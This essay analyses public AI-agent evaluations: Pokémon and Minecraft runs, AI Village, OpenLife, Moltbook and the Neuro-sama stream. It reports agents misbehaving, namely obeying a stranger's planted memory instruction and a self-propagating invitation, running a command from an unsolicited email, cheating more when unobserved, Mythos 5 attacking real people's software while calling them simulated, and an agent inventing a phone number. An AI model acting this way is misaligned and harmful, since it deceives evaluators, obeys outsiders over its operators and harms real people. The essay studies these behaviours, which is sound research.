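The harness doesn't seem to explain why Claude Fable 5 beat *Pokémon FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Red*. ThePrint reported that the model finished the game from raw screenshots, with no maps, guides or information from the game's memory. Anthropic wrote on its launch page that earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools.

Anthropic released *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision* as a 52-second time-lapse video, not a public stream, and the video is too short to show where the model got stuck. Even a vision-only harness has to turn the model's replies into button presses and give it some form of memory.

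Fable 5 had evidently also absorbed walkthroughs in training, so it could draw on them even though the harness supplied none. In *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze repeated the set-up and read the model's reasoning. The model had written down where to go, whom to see and what to collect for an early errand 141 turns before it received the parcel. It also recognised a minor opponent from his opening line and tried to recall which Pokémon he used.

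Memorised knowledge belongs to the model in the sense that nobody supplied it during the run. But it won't help with tasks that have no walkthrough, and those are the tasks most people want to know about. All the Pokémon runs share this problem. Zhang's first Gemini run got past one town quickly because Gemini had memorised that the exit was behind a tree the player can cut down. Claude's early runs lacked this information.

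In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze kept the model and harness the same and changed the game. Fable 5 played 2,000 turns of a fan-made Pokémon game that came out only in January 2026, using a Chinese translation of the Spanish original. This is a sensible but incomplete way to separate knowledge from skill, because a modified Pokémon game mainly takes away the memorised route and keeps many of the creatures and rules that the model has read about.

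### Why "Gemini beat Claude" was not a fair comparison

In April 2025 Gemini was nearly twice as far through the game as Claude, after about 68,000 actions compared with Claude's 215,000. Logan Kilpatrick, who led product for Google's AI Studio, publicised the lead on Twitter and mentioned that the two models had different harnesses. Bradshaw explains why the harness matters too much for this comparison to show which model was better.

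Both harnesses gave the model written advice, marked-up screenshots, facts from the game's memory, a place for notes and a second copy of itself as a critic. But Gemini also got more detailed labels and a text map, when neither model could read the screen reliably. Bradshaw thought Claude might have the better route-finder. A commenter disagreed, because Claude's could reach only squares on the screen, and a model that spends a long time in a maze may have forgotten its plan by the time it gets out.

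Zhang was also changing his harness as Gemini played. On 14 April he added the route-finding helper, and Gemini used it to solve a maze in the villains' hideout. He also told Gemini that it had to speak to a certain character twice, a requirement caused by a bug in the game. On the archived "About" page of Gemini Plays Pokemon, he said that his interventions improved Gemini's general reasoning and were never specific hints. Yet Bradshaw reports that Zhang once told Gemini to stay on one floor of the hideout and solve the maze there, though the hint had little effect because Gemini left the floor anyway.

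Zhang asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark, and when someone asked why Gemini was doing so much better than Claude, he replied, "Better framework, in my opinion." One of Bradshaw's readers objected that nobody had claimed the test was rigorous, and that getting so far with a fairly light harness was an achievement regardless of how Claude did. It was an achievement, but Kilpatrick's post still encouraged people to compare the models, and that comparison needed a shared harness.

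*Research Notes* came closest to a controlled comparison of models, using almost the same harness for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The differences were small. Gemini's vision was slightly better, Claude abandoned mistaken beliefs sooner, and o3 remembered the most but was slow to give up its errors. *Research Notes* expresses doubt that Gemini was better overall, and suggests that it may have got further than Claude only because it could recognise one particular tree.

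Even this harness could not be identical for every model. The original software delivered the screenshot and game facts as tool output, which worked well for Claude. o3 often ignored information delivered this way, so the author moved it into an ordinary message. Using the same format for every model would have made o3 look worse than it was. A fair comparison may therefore need small differences between harnesses, and deciding which differences are fair requires judgment.

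Google may well have been ahead on this game anyway. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a Gemini model finished *Blue* around March 2026 without the minimap or the two ready-made helpers. Its harness was comparable to Claude's, although the model could still write code to find routes. It finished about two months before Claude did, which is much better evidence than the 2025 race. By then Zhang had also raced two Gemini models against each other on stream, in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Both models had the same operator and game, so differences between streams can't explain the result, but each model had only one run.

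### One model in two harnesses

Gemini 2.5 Pro's second run of *Blue* took half as long as its first. The finished harness probably accounts for much of the improvement, but nobody can say how much, because the runs differed in other ways. Google had updated the model in between, and Zhang had started telling it to behave like someone who had never played before, which seems to have reduced its false assumptions. The first run also included all the time Gemini spent in a half-built harness. The second included a difficult optional cave that Gemini had skipped in the first, so the improvement may be larger than it looks.

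Karten and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. In one of their competition's two tracks, agents fought Pokémon battles against each other. An agent's rating is its estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The organisers tested two small Google models, Gemma 3 1B and the larger Gemma 3 4B, in two harnesses. Their new PokéAgent harness was designed for reasoning models, while the older PokéChamp uses the model inside a minimax search. Minimax looks ahead and picks the move with the best outcome if the opponent replies as well as possible.

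| Model | PokéAgent harness | PokéChamp harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 13% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 25% | 47% |

Suppose a developer starts with the smaller model in the PokéAgent harness and ends with the larger one in PokéChamp. The rating rises by 34 points, from 13% to 47%. If the developer changes the model first, the gain divides into

(25 − 13) + (47 − 25) = 12 points for the model + 22 for the harness.

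If the developer changes the harness first, it divides into

(42 − 13) + (47 − 42) = 29 points for the harness + 5 for the model.

The model's share is 35% by the first calculation and 15% by the second, and both are correct. They differ because the search helps the weaker model more, which leaves less for a better model to add. Averaging them would credit the model with 8.5 points, which isn't what it adds in either order. A result has a definite "model's share" only if the harness helps every model equally, and on this evidence it doesn't.

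A good harness can also hide large differences between models. With the search, Gemma 3 1B matched the rating that the far larger Kimi K2.5 got in the PokéAgent harness. When all the models used the PokéAgent harness, their results ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 1B to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 70%.

### The PokéAgent Challenge

The competition's other track resembles the streams more closely. Agents had to play *Pokémon Emerald* from the start through defeating the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones on the way. They all received the screen and a few facts about their team, such as its health, but not the positions of obstacles. The game kept running while they generated their next action. The average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best took 18 minutes.

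Karten and colleagues varied the model and the harness separately. Without a harness, the leading models completed effectively none of the route. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed or got stuck in conversations. Claude Code and its equivalents from OpenAI and Google also lost track of where they were in the game. The same kinds of model could finish with the organisers' own harness, which has a route-finder, a store of knowledge and helpers for battles and checking progress.

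Run times differed widely between models even when the harness was the same. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Sonnet's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest with the same setup.

These results depend on some of the organisers' choices. Because the game doesn't wait, faster models have an advantage over models that reason for longer. An entry called Deepest came fifth by time but used the fewest actions, 649 against the winner's 1,608. The organisers also designed the successful harness specifically for this game, so its lead over Claude Code shows the value of specialised software more than any general weakness in programming tools. The route is also short, and a test of the first gym would not reveal failures like that of Claude Opus 4.5, which did well early in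 *Red* and then spent weeks looking for one key.

Karten and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models need a harness to make any progress, but that finding may already be out of date. Three months later, Fable 5 finished *FireRed* with screenshots alone. The two tests are not equivalent, because Fable 5 is a newer model, played a different game, and had at least a minimal harness. But on the streams, Claude also won *Red* after Hershey had removed several aids, and Gemini won *Blue* without its text map. As models improve, they need less help to finish these games, though good tools may still make them faster.

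Heatz, the winner of the *Emerald* track, used a language model in a way that makes it even harder to divide credit between the model and the harness. The model split the route into smaller goals and wrote a program for each one. Heatz then trained small neural networks to copy those programs and improve on them. The networks finished in 40 minutes 13 seconds, more than twice as fast as the best entry in which a language model chose the moves. The second-place team used a trained network and no language model, and finished in 1 hour 14 minutes.

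### Minecraft agents that write their own programs

In the Pokémon streams, the model mostly uses tools that a developer has written for it. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), Faldor, Singh and Raileanu of Google DeepMind left the agents to write most of their own tools. In October 2026, they put four agents into a randomly generated Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Researchers could watch on a live dashboard, but the public couldn't.

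The agents controlled their characters through Mineflayer, a free programming library. To act, an agent wrote a short program, for example to walk somewhere and dig up all the iron nearby, then ran it and read the text that came back. The four agents wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours 14 minutes. At Google's introductory prices, the model use cost about $520.

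The agents produced much of what a Pokémon developer would normally provide. They divided up jobs in the game's chat, kept shared notes and wrote 42 reusable helper functions. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent discovered a fault in how Mineflayer crafts items and warned the others, and a fix for it appears in 655 later programs. To find the underground fortress that leads to the dragon, an agent threw two magical eyes from different places, recorded their flight and calculated where the two lines crossed, which gave a location only 43 metres off.

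Mineflayer still gave the agents exact information about the blocks and creatures around them, even behind solid rock, and about the dragon's internal state. This is comparable to reading Pokémon's memory, and Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from the screen would be much harder. A plug-in also planned the agents' routes around obstacles. In the standard instructions, the agents were told to build reusable tools and write down lessons, although not which ones.

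The model had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training, but the agents didn't always use this knowledge in their plans. Many guides to the game explain that crystals on tall pillars heal the dragon. The agents began their attempts to kill it after about 13 hours, but didn't work out until about hour 21 that the crystals were why it kept returning to full health. A strategy prompt with one sentence about crystals might have saved them hours, and viewers who saw only the victory would not have known that the prompt included it.

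Two hobby projects had reported killing the dragon shortly before. One gave a single Claude Opus 5 agent 37 ready-made, high-level Minecraft tools. The other, Malde's *Astra and JEV Minecraft agent* (September 2026), used one model to plan and another to select actions. Its agent played a fixed world chosen for speedrunning, on the Peaceful setting, where most monsters never appear. About 22% of the DeepMind agents' programs ended in an error. When a model only selects actions, whoever decides which actions are available has already ruled out many of the mistakes those agents made.

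AI beat Minecraft in all three projects, but they tested different abilities. The DeepMind agents had the least ready-made help, but there were four of them, and they played on Easy. The Opus 5 agent had far more help and played alone on Normal, where monsters do more damage. Nobody can therefore rank the models from these runs. The DeepMind run is the best evidence of the three that a model can build its own tools during a long task. Faldor and colleagues describe the first run they launched, so they didn't pick the best of many attempts.

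### What this means for the Village

The Village's operators noticed no major difference between their two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, even though one ran in a harness based on Claude Code, and Claude Code did very badly at *Pokémon Emerald* in PokéAgent. The results are compatible because the Village compared two general-purpose harnesses, while PokéAgent compared general-purpose harnesses with a specialised one.

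The Village's goals also consist largely of writing, programming and using websites, which AI companies train their models to do. Replacing one general harness with another seems to matter little for that kind of work, at least for a capable model. The check is less informative about weaker models, and the Gemma ratings suggest that better tools would help them most. For example, a tool that let Gemini 2.5 Pro press buttons by name might have made it a passable shopkeeper in 2025 and given viewers a very different impression of the same model.

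## How being watched changes what agents do

Viewers, like the harness, can change an agent's behaviour. They sometimes act on it directly, by helping it, distracting it, giving it money or planting an idea in its memory. An agent may also behave differently because it believes it is being watched or tested, even if nobody interferes. Direct influence usually leaves a message in the log, but outsiders may find no trace of a belief about being tested. Both problems matter most for agents that have other work to do, since an AI VTuber is built to respond to its audience.

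### What viewers did in the open chat

In the Village's first months, viewers wrote in the same chat as the agents, and AI Digest's timeline shows how much this could change a week's work. In June 2025 a user promoting an esoteric productivity framework came close to "jailbreaking" the agents, or getting them to ignore their instructions. While the agents were competing to run online shops, trolls told them elaborate stories about surging squirrel stocks. In mid-August the agents lost two days because they couldn't share a working link to an online form, until a human found the right address. Free pizzas also arrived for their first public event while they were trying to order some.

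Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these summaries, so some details may be wrong. But the pizzas show why the early results need careful interpretation, because anyone who judged the event by its outcome would have wrongly concluded that the agents arranged the food.

The exact end of this period is unclear. Binksmith gives a closing date of August 2025, which fits the trolling in early July and the rescued form in mid-August, although the person who found the link may have been a member of staff. The team also described switching the chat off as an experiment at one point, so it may have been off for a while before it closed for good. The closure doesn't allow a clean comparison because three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4, joined on 18 August, around the same time that the Village lost its human advisers.

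### Two fundraisers, with and without an audience in the chat

The Village's agents raised $1,984 in their spring 2025 charity fundraiser, when anyone could write to them, and $510 in their 2026 fundraiser, when nobody could. The operators aimed for a similar number of hours each time, but several other things had changed, so the results don't show how much of the roughly $1,500 difference came from the open chat.

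| Difference | 2025 | 2026 | Likely effect on the 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Open to viewers | Agents only | Lower |
| Novelty | First fundraiser of its kind | People use agents at work | Lower |
| Promotion | Twitter and messages to people | Mostly aimed at other AIs | Lower |
| Contacting strangers | Unrestricted | Restricted | Lower |
| Models | Early 2025 | Much more capable | Higher |

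The two totals alone can't show how much each of the five causes contributed. AI Village attributes the difference mainly to the audience, because the people following the agents were the main source of donations in 2025 and fewer people followed them in 2026. That explanation is plausible, but it combines two causes. Some viewers may have left because the chat was closed and they could no longer take part, and others because an AI fundraiser had lost its novelty.

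The agents' choice of audience probably also mattered. They had spent the previous week talking to agents outside the Village, and they promoted the fundraiser in the same places. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging site for agents, where few readers probably had money to give. If the operators had scheduled the fundraiser after a different goal, the agents might have spent more time trying to reach humans. On Twitter, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained hundreds of followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 barely reached ten a year later.

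In 2025, viewers could both advise the agents and donate to them. This complicates evaluation, because viewers could improve the agents' work and also raise the score by which others would judge it. AI Digest could have learned a good deal by asking each donor whether they had been watching. It could learn more from the side village it still keeps open to humans, by giving the same models the same goal in both villages and repeating this with several goals.

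### Ideas that arrive after the chat closes

Viewers could still reach the agents after the chat was closed. In November 2025 the agents started blogs on the newsletter site Substack, and a reader calling themselves Anomie sent Claude Opus 4.5 a private message while the Village was offline. The message said it was "most vital" that Opus remember two lines by the poet W. B. Yeats, which would be important soon. Opus recognised the poem, replied that it was intrigued and saved the lines in its memory under a heading marked critical, although Anomie had given no reason and had no authority over the agent. The lines would then be part of everything Opus read until it next rewrote its notes.

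A second reader noticed this and asked Opus 4.5 in a public comment whether it was too gullible for long tasks, suggesting that it write a post on the subject. Opus 4.5 wrote one the next day. Claude Opus 4.1 thought the comment was addressed to it and wrote a post too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for the comment on the wrong blog, which led Opus 4.5 to doubt its own reply. This reader was also the outside observer who published a log of that day. The log is useful, but much of what it describes began with the observer's own question.

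Some of the help came from people who wanted the agents to succeed. The agents approached Lighthaven, a venue with close ties to the AI safety community, about hosting their 2025 event. Lighthaven declined, partly because the deal wasn't attractive but largely because an event there would have felt more fake than one at a mainstream venue. Someone involved in the decision complained that sympathetic insiders were helping the agents, when the interesting question was whether the agents could persuade people who had never heard of the project.

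A member of the Village team mostly agreed, and thought the agents would be very unlikely to contact Lighthaven unless viewers suggested it. The team member added that asking sympathetic people for help is a good strategy, so an agent that thinks of it unaided has shown some awareness of its situation. This seems right, and readers can often tell whether the idea was the agent's own by checking the log for who named the venue first.

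### Sorting messages by what prompted them

One way to estimate how much an agent depends on company is to count how often it acts when nobody has spoken to it. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) did this for six agents that ran without an assigned task for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. The agents woke on a schedule, posted publicly on X, and talked with one another and with humans on Discord. The researchers classed a Discord message as a reaction if anyone had written in the previous 15 minutes, and otherwise as spontaneous.

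At first the agents were almost entirely reactive. Their default instructions described each one as a personal assistant with no independent goals and encouraged it to stay silent unless someone addressed it. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed these instructions and told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world. Spontaneous messages then rose steeply and came to dominate. The researchers made other changes during the run and say they can't cleanly separate the agents' own tendencies from the effect of the new description.

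A few sentences in a prompt may strongly affect how much an agent depends on the people around it, so neither the early figure nor the later one shows whether agents are naturally passive or naturally take the initiative. Outsiders can't check this for the Village, because AI Digest hasn't released its exact prompts.

The 15-minute rule also makes the result depend on how busy the channel is. If other participants post at random moments, *r* times an hour on average, the chance that at least one of them wrote in the last 15 minutes is 1 − e^(−*r*/4). The rule would therefore misclassify 63% of self-started messages as reactions when others post four messages an hour, but only 22% when they post one. In May the researchers gave the agents an allowance of $15 a day. Total messages then fell while the spontaneous share stayed high, which may partly reflect the quieter channel. The rule can't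 easily explain the earlier rise in that share, though, because the agents were becoming more active then.

The presence of others affected what the agents wrote as well as when they wrote it. The researchers used a text-comparison model to test how easily they could tell the agents apart. In writing that no message had prompted, the agents became more distinct from one another until mid-May and stayed fairly distinct afterwards. In Discord conversation they remained almost indistinguishable, even though they ran on models from several companies. This is partly unsurprising, because the comparison measures subject matter more than personality, and participants in a conversation tend to discuss the same thing. The result is still a reason not to judge a model's character mainly from group chat, which is the easiest part of the Village to read.

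Strangers could also steer these agents. An agent named sami built a small game largely because someone on a forum asked for it. Another, liv, ran a command with a software access key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. The agents later began recording how much they trusted each contact. They had also learned about the experiment, whose purpose the researchers left out of their prompts but did not hide from them. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agents' reflections on their own existence may come from what they learned about the experiment.

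### How much of Moltbook came from humans

OpenLife's researchers could tell which messages people had written, but outsiders often couldn't do the same on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Only agents were supposed to post there, while humans watched. By 12 February, the site had more than 2.6 million registered agents (Li, Ma and colleagues, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, 2026). The agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion based on crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. Screenshots spread quickly, and some prominent viewers took them as a sign that machines were developing a society of their own.

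Ning Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that humans drove most of what went viral. Security researchers had already found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook then claimed, and journalists found that a flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several famous screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site.

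Li looked for human influence in the timing of posts. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, the software OpenLife is also built on. OpenClaw wakes an agent every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, and a person who prompts it at odd moments will make the gaps between posts uneven. Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which he counts as human-influenced.

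But uneven timing can have other causes. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, with no human involved. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). If it posts on half of its wake-ups, the coefficient is 0.71, which is too high for the agent to be classified as autonomous. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of them to get below the cutoff of 0.5.

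The site also went offline for about 44 hours during the 14 days that Li studied. If the calculation included that gap, an agent that posted exactly every four hours before and after the shutdown would score about 1.02 over the whole period, just inside the human-influenced range.

Li relies mainly on this shutdown to validate the method, because the timing scores were not significantly related to promotional language or to the characteristics of the owners' accounts. All agents had to log in again to return. Li reports in one passage that human-operated agents came back first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, but writes in another that autonomous agents resumed before human operators did because they needed no reconfiguration. This contradiction makes the shutdown poor support for the 54.8% figure.

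The origins of the viral themes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Li found that none of the six themes he examined began with a clearly autonomous agent, but he could classify the first poster by timing for only four. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous and each theme starts with a random agent, the chance that none of those four first posters is autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%.

Li's clearest evidence of human control, which doesn't depend on the categories, comes from four accounts that wrote nearly a third of the comments in part of his data, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart. The agents' popular habit of talking fondly about "my human" closely matched a suggestion in the site's own instructions. Humans clearly had a lot of influence on Moltbook, but the share of posts they were responsible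 for remains unknown.

*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes one attempt to spread an idea there. An invitation contained instructions for every agent that read it to post in a particular forum, attach the invitation's full text, and save the rule in its memory. A few agents complied, much as Opus had with the Yeats quotation. But the great majority of the messages came from seven accounts that posted in near-perfect rhythm, probably under one person's direction. Once those accounts stopped, the other agents stopped too, and there was no sign that any agent had passed the idea to another. Someone who saw only the number of posts could easily have concluded that a belief was spreading quickly through the population.

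Studies that treat Moltbook as a sample of agent behaviour have the same problem. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) acknowledges that some of its material may come from humans imitating agents, and describes its findings as patterns on the site. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, treat every user as an AI agent. They found that 65% of comments shared no distinguishing words with the post they appeared under, and only 5% were replies to other comments. They take this as a warning that capable agents will talk past one another unless designers give them a way to coordinate. They may be right, but a script that pastes slogans under thousands of posts would produce the same pattern. The four accounts Li identified can't be the whole explanation, because their comments would make up only about 4% of the 3.5 million that Shekkizhar and Earle collected.

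The Village's operators control their agents' accounts and post their own messages openly in the chat, so researchers can say much more confidently which agent did what. Moltbook had far more agents, but the Village's smaller, better-labelled record is more useful for research on behaviour.

### When an agent thinks it is being tested

Researchers can look up who wrote to an agent, but it is harder to tell whether the agent showed evaluation awareness, meaning that it believed, rightly or wrongly, that it was being tested. A possible case from the Village is Gemini 3.1's warning about "context collapse within the simulation." The warning grew out of a sensible note about avoiding repetitive threads, so the word "simulation" may not have changed anything the agent did.

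The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in its laboratory tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave rather than what it is able to do.

Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to examine transcripts of its automated tests. A second model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tested model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The share of transcripts that scored 6 or more was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

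The 96% and 43% figures are compatible because they measure different things in different tests. A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. As cheema points out, even the 43% figure doesn't show the direction or size of the change in behaviour, which is what evaluators most need to know.

An experiment on a related Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, gives some idea of the size of this effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour, the share of attempts in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated on 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment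 was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

The 34% may itself be too low, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test without being told. Suppose it did so in half of those attempts, and that suspicion has the same effect as the added line. Its cheating rate when it suspects nothing, *x*, would then satisfy

0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × *x* = 34%,

which gives *x* = 61%. On these assumptions Fable 5.2 would cheat slightly more than Fable 5.1 when it thought nobody was testing it, and its apparent improvement would come entirely from recognising tests. Nobody has measured the true share, but the example shows how little a low cheating rate proves about a model that can tell when it is in a test.

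Awareness can also make behaviour worse. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Its talk of simulation may therefore have been partly an excuse. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

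This advice applies more strongly to streams whose agents can use the internet. When a Village agent emails a stranger, that person is real whatever the agent believes. If the agent reasoned that the recipient was simulated, that might help explain a harmful email but would hardly excuse it.

### Tests of ability and tests of conduct

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues that evaluation awareness mainly threatens tests of conduct. Honest behavior during a test may show only that an agent is honest when someone is checking, but an agent that publishes an iPhone app has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. Kapoor and colleagues therefore told their agent that they were evaluating it. They thought a capable model would probably work this out anyway, and they wanted it to know that it could ask for help with obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, the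 puzzles websites use to block bots.

The argument works less well for failures than for successes, because a model that knows it is being tested could fail on purpose. An agent's conduct and performance are also linked in a long task. The researchers told their agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for human help. They suspect this may have encouraged it to give Apple an invented phone number instead of asking the researchers for one. The agent still showed that it could get an app approved, but the description of the test may have made it less honest.

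By this reasoning, evaluation awareness is a small problem for the Pokémon streams. A model may well recognise the game as a test, but it can't fake beating the final opponents. Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for the Village, because many of its most interesting results concern lying, cheating and kindness. For instance, Claude agents' refusal to use a chess engine could reflect a settled habit or a suspicion that someone was testing whether they would cheat.

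### Whether a stream looks like a test

An agent should find a stream harder to recognise as a test than a typical laboratory task. The websites work, strangers reply unpredictably, and the agent may have months of notes about projects with no obvious connection to an experiment. Laboratory tests of honesty often pair a short task with a temptation, and peralice describes the trap for Fable 5.2 as very obvious. In the Village, an agent may go days without an opportunity to misbehave, and the opportunities that arise are often unplanned.

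Other features, however, suggest an experiment. A new goal arrives on most Mondays, several AI models share a chat room, and a small team of humans occasionally announces repairs. Some goals were openly tests. In July 2025 the operators asked the agents to design a benchmark and test themselves on it, and in September they asked them to take personality tests. Agents that kept notes on those weeks have good reason to think later goals are experiments too.

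Village agents may know that they have an audience but not which of their actions anyone will judge. This could affect their behaviour differently from a belief that a specific task is a test. People in an open-plan office probably behave a little better all day, whereas people taking a driving test behave much better for half an hour. If agents are similar, a stream would make every agent look somewhat better behaved than it would be in private. This would distort comparisons between agents on the same stream less, but it would still distort them if one model were more sensitive to observation than another, as Fable 5.2 seems to be compared with Fable 5.1.

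No one seems to have published a rate of evaluation awareness for the Village, so the comparison with laboratory tasks is unsettled. Researchers with access to the logs could search the agents' reasoning for mentions of tests, simulations and observers, as the team did for statements of intent to deceive. They could then check whether each agent behaves differently in the hours after such a mention. The search would miss suspicions that an agent didn't write down. Anthropic's method can detect some of these, but it requires access to a model's internal states, which outsiders don't have for most models in the Village.

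A direct experiment would be more informative. The operators could give fresh copies of a model the same private goal, tell only half of them that the public is watching, and use enough copies to distinguish a real effect from chance. They could not stream either group, because a copy that could look up its own stream would soon learn that it was being watched.

### What published logs may teach later models

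Openness could make this problem worse over time. Kapoor and colleagues publish their evaluations and expect that future agents may come across the descriptions while working on something else. The OpenLife agents have already encountered accounts of their own experiment and sometimes discussed them. A Village agent can find such accounts with an ordinary web search, because the operators' blog describes past goals, the agents' mistakes and each model's reputation.

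Public attention could also change agents' behaviour through training, though this is less certain. AI Digest restricts training on its dataset, but the restriction may not cover everything that journalists, viewers and the agents themselves have written about the Village on the open web. Claude Fable 5 evidently learned Pokémon walkthroughs in training, so later models have probably learned some of this material. A model trained on accounts of the Village might recognise a similar chat room within a few turns. It might also have learned that Claude agents refuse to cheat and that Gemini agents despair, and could act out those descriptions.

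There is no direct evidence yet that published accounts of the Village have changed any model's behaviour. Researchers could look for it by removing the names from a typical Village prompt and asking models what kind of situation it describes. If newer models recognised the Village much more often than an equally realistic set-up that nobody had written about, the published accounts would be the likely cause, since a general improvement at spotting tests should raise both rates.

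## What the need to entertain does to a stream

Claude Plays Pokémon and the AI Village are tests that the public can also watch, whereas an AI VTuber such as Neuro-sama exists solely to hold an audience. AI VTuber streams are therefore the best place to see how the need to entertain changes what an agent does. Operators of other streams face the same pressure to a lesser degree.

### How Neuro-sama became a performer

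A British programmer known as Vedal created Neuro-sama. It began in 2018 as a neural network that played the rhythm game *osu!* and couldn't talk, according to *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?* (Wei, He and Tyson, 2025). On 19 December 2022 Vedal relaunched it with an animated body, a synthetic voice and a language model to generate its words.

During a stream, the model answers some of the viewers' chat messages aloud. *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?*, the Annenberg School for Communication's summary of research by Wanyan Wu and Jessa Lingel, reports that these exchanges also become part of the data the model learns from. A joke that viewers enjoy one evening could influence replies months later. Vedal has declined to explain how the speech model works, so outsiders can't tell how strong this influence is.

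Nine days after the relaunch, a viewer asked Neuro-sama about the Holocaust, and it replied, "I'm not sure if I believe it" (Morrissy, 2023, *AI VTuber Neuro-sama Banned From Twitch After Holocaust Denial Comment*). Vedal tightened its filter, began selecting its training data by hand and started moderating the chat. On 11 January 2023, Twitch nevertheless suspended the channel for two weeks, citing "hateful conduct". Twitch's rules forbid genocide denial, and most people assumed the Holocaust remark was the reason. Vedal, however, told fans he was "not sure why" (Kotaku, 2023). He planned to spend the two weeks on upgrades.

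When the filter blocks a reply, Neuro-sama says "filtered" instead, so viewers know when it has blocked something. Most chatbots block such text silently. The word has also become part of the entertainment, which gives viewers a reason to try to trigger the filter.

Vedal has a strong financial reason to keep the show lively. A Hype Train is a Twitch counter that rises while viewers buy subscriptions and Bits, a virtual currency for cheering, in quick succession. On 1 January 2025, Neuro-sama's fans set a record of level 111 by buying 84,904 subscriptions and about 1.2 million Bits. Tubefilter (2025) estimated that this earned nearly $212,000 from subscriptions and $12,000 from Bits, assuming Twitch kept half the subscription money. TechRadar's *Twitch’s most subscribed streamer is not human* describes two later records, level 123 in December 2025 and level 126 two weeks after that. The second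 included 126,273 subscriptions, which on Tubefilter's assumptions would have earned about $315,000 in a few hours.

These records are less informative about the size of the audience. In 2025 the channel received over 18,000 subscriptions through a promotion by the game *Valorant*. In January 2026 it became the most subscribed channel on Twitch, but Spilled.gg's *Vedal987 hits 162,000 active Twitch subscriptions and becomes the platform’s most-subscribed channel* reports that about 158,000 of its 162,000 subscriptions were gifts. One fan can buy many gift subscriptions. By 26 January the human streamer Jynxzi was back in first place, according to Horetski's (2026) *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987’s AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer*. A human VTuber, Camila, had kept the record Hype Train going with promises to viewers, including one to pay for a new character design, though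 TechRadar took the record as a sign of growing acceptance of AI personalities, or at least interest in them.

### What the viewers pay for

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, surveyed 334 of Neuro-sama's fans, interviewed 12 and analysed the chat from eight ordinary streams. Asked what had first attracted them, 92% of fans rated the fun of the interaction between the AI and its community as important, and 90% said the same of the unpredictable atmosphere.

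In 20.62 hours of chat logs, viewers posted 550,628 messages, more than seven a second, and no performer could answer more than a small fraction of them. Viewers paid 838 times to have a message highlighted. About 85% of these paid messages tried to steer the show, for instance with a question or an order, which works out to roughly one every 1 minute 45 seconds. For the two human VTubers in the comparison, more than half of the paid messages were reactions to something the streamer had already said or done. A model sorted the messages, but its labels matched a human's on all 50 that Ye and colleagues checked, so the contrast is probably real.

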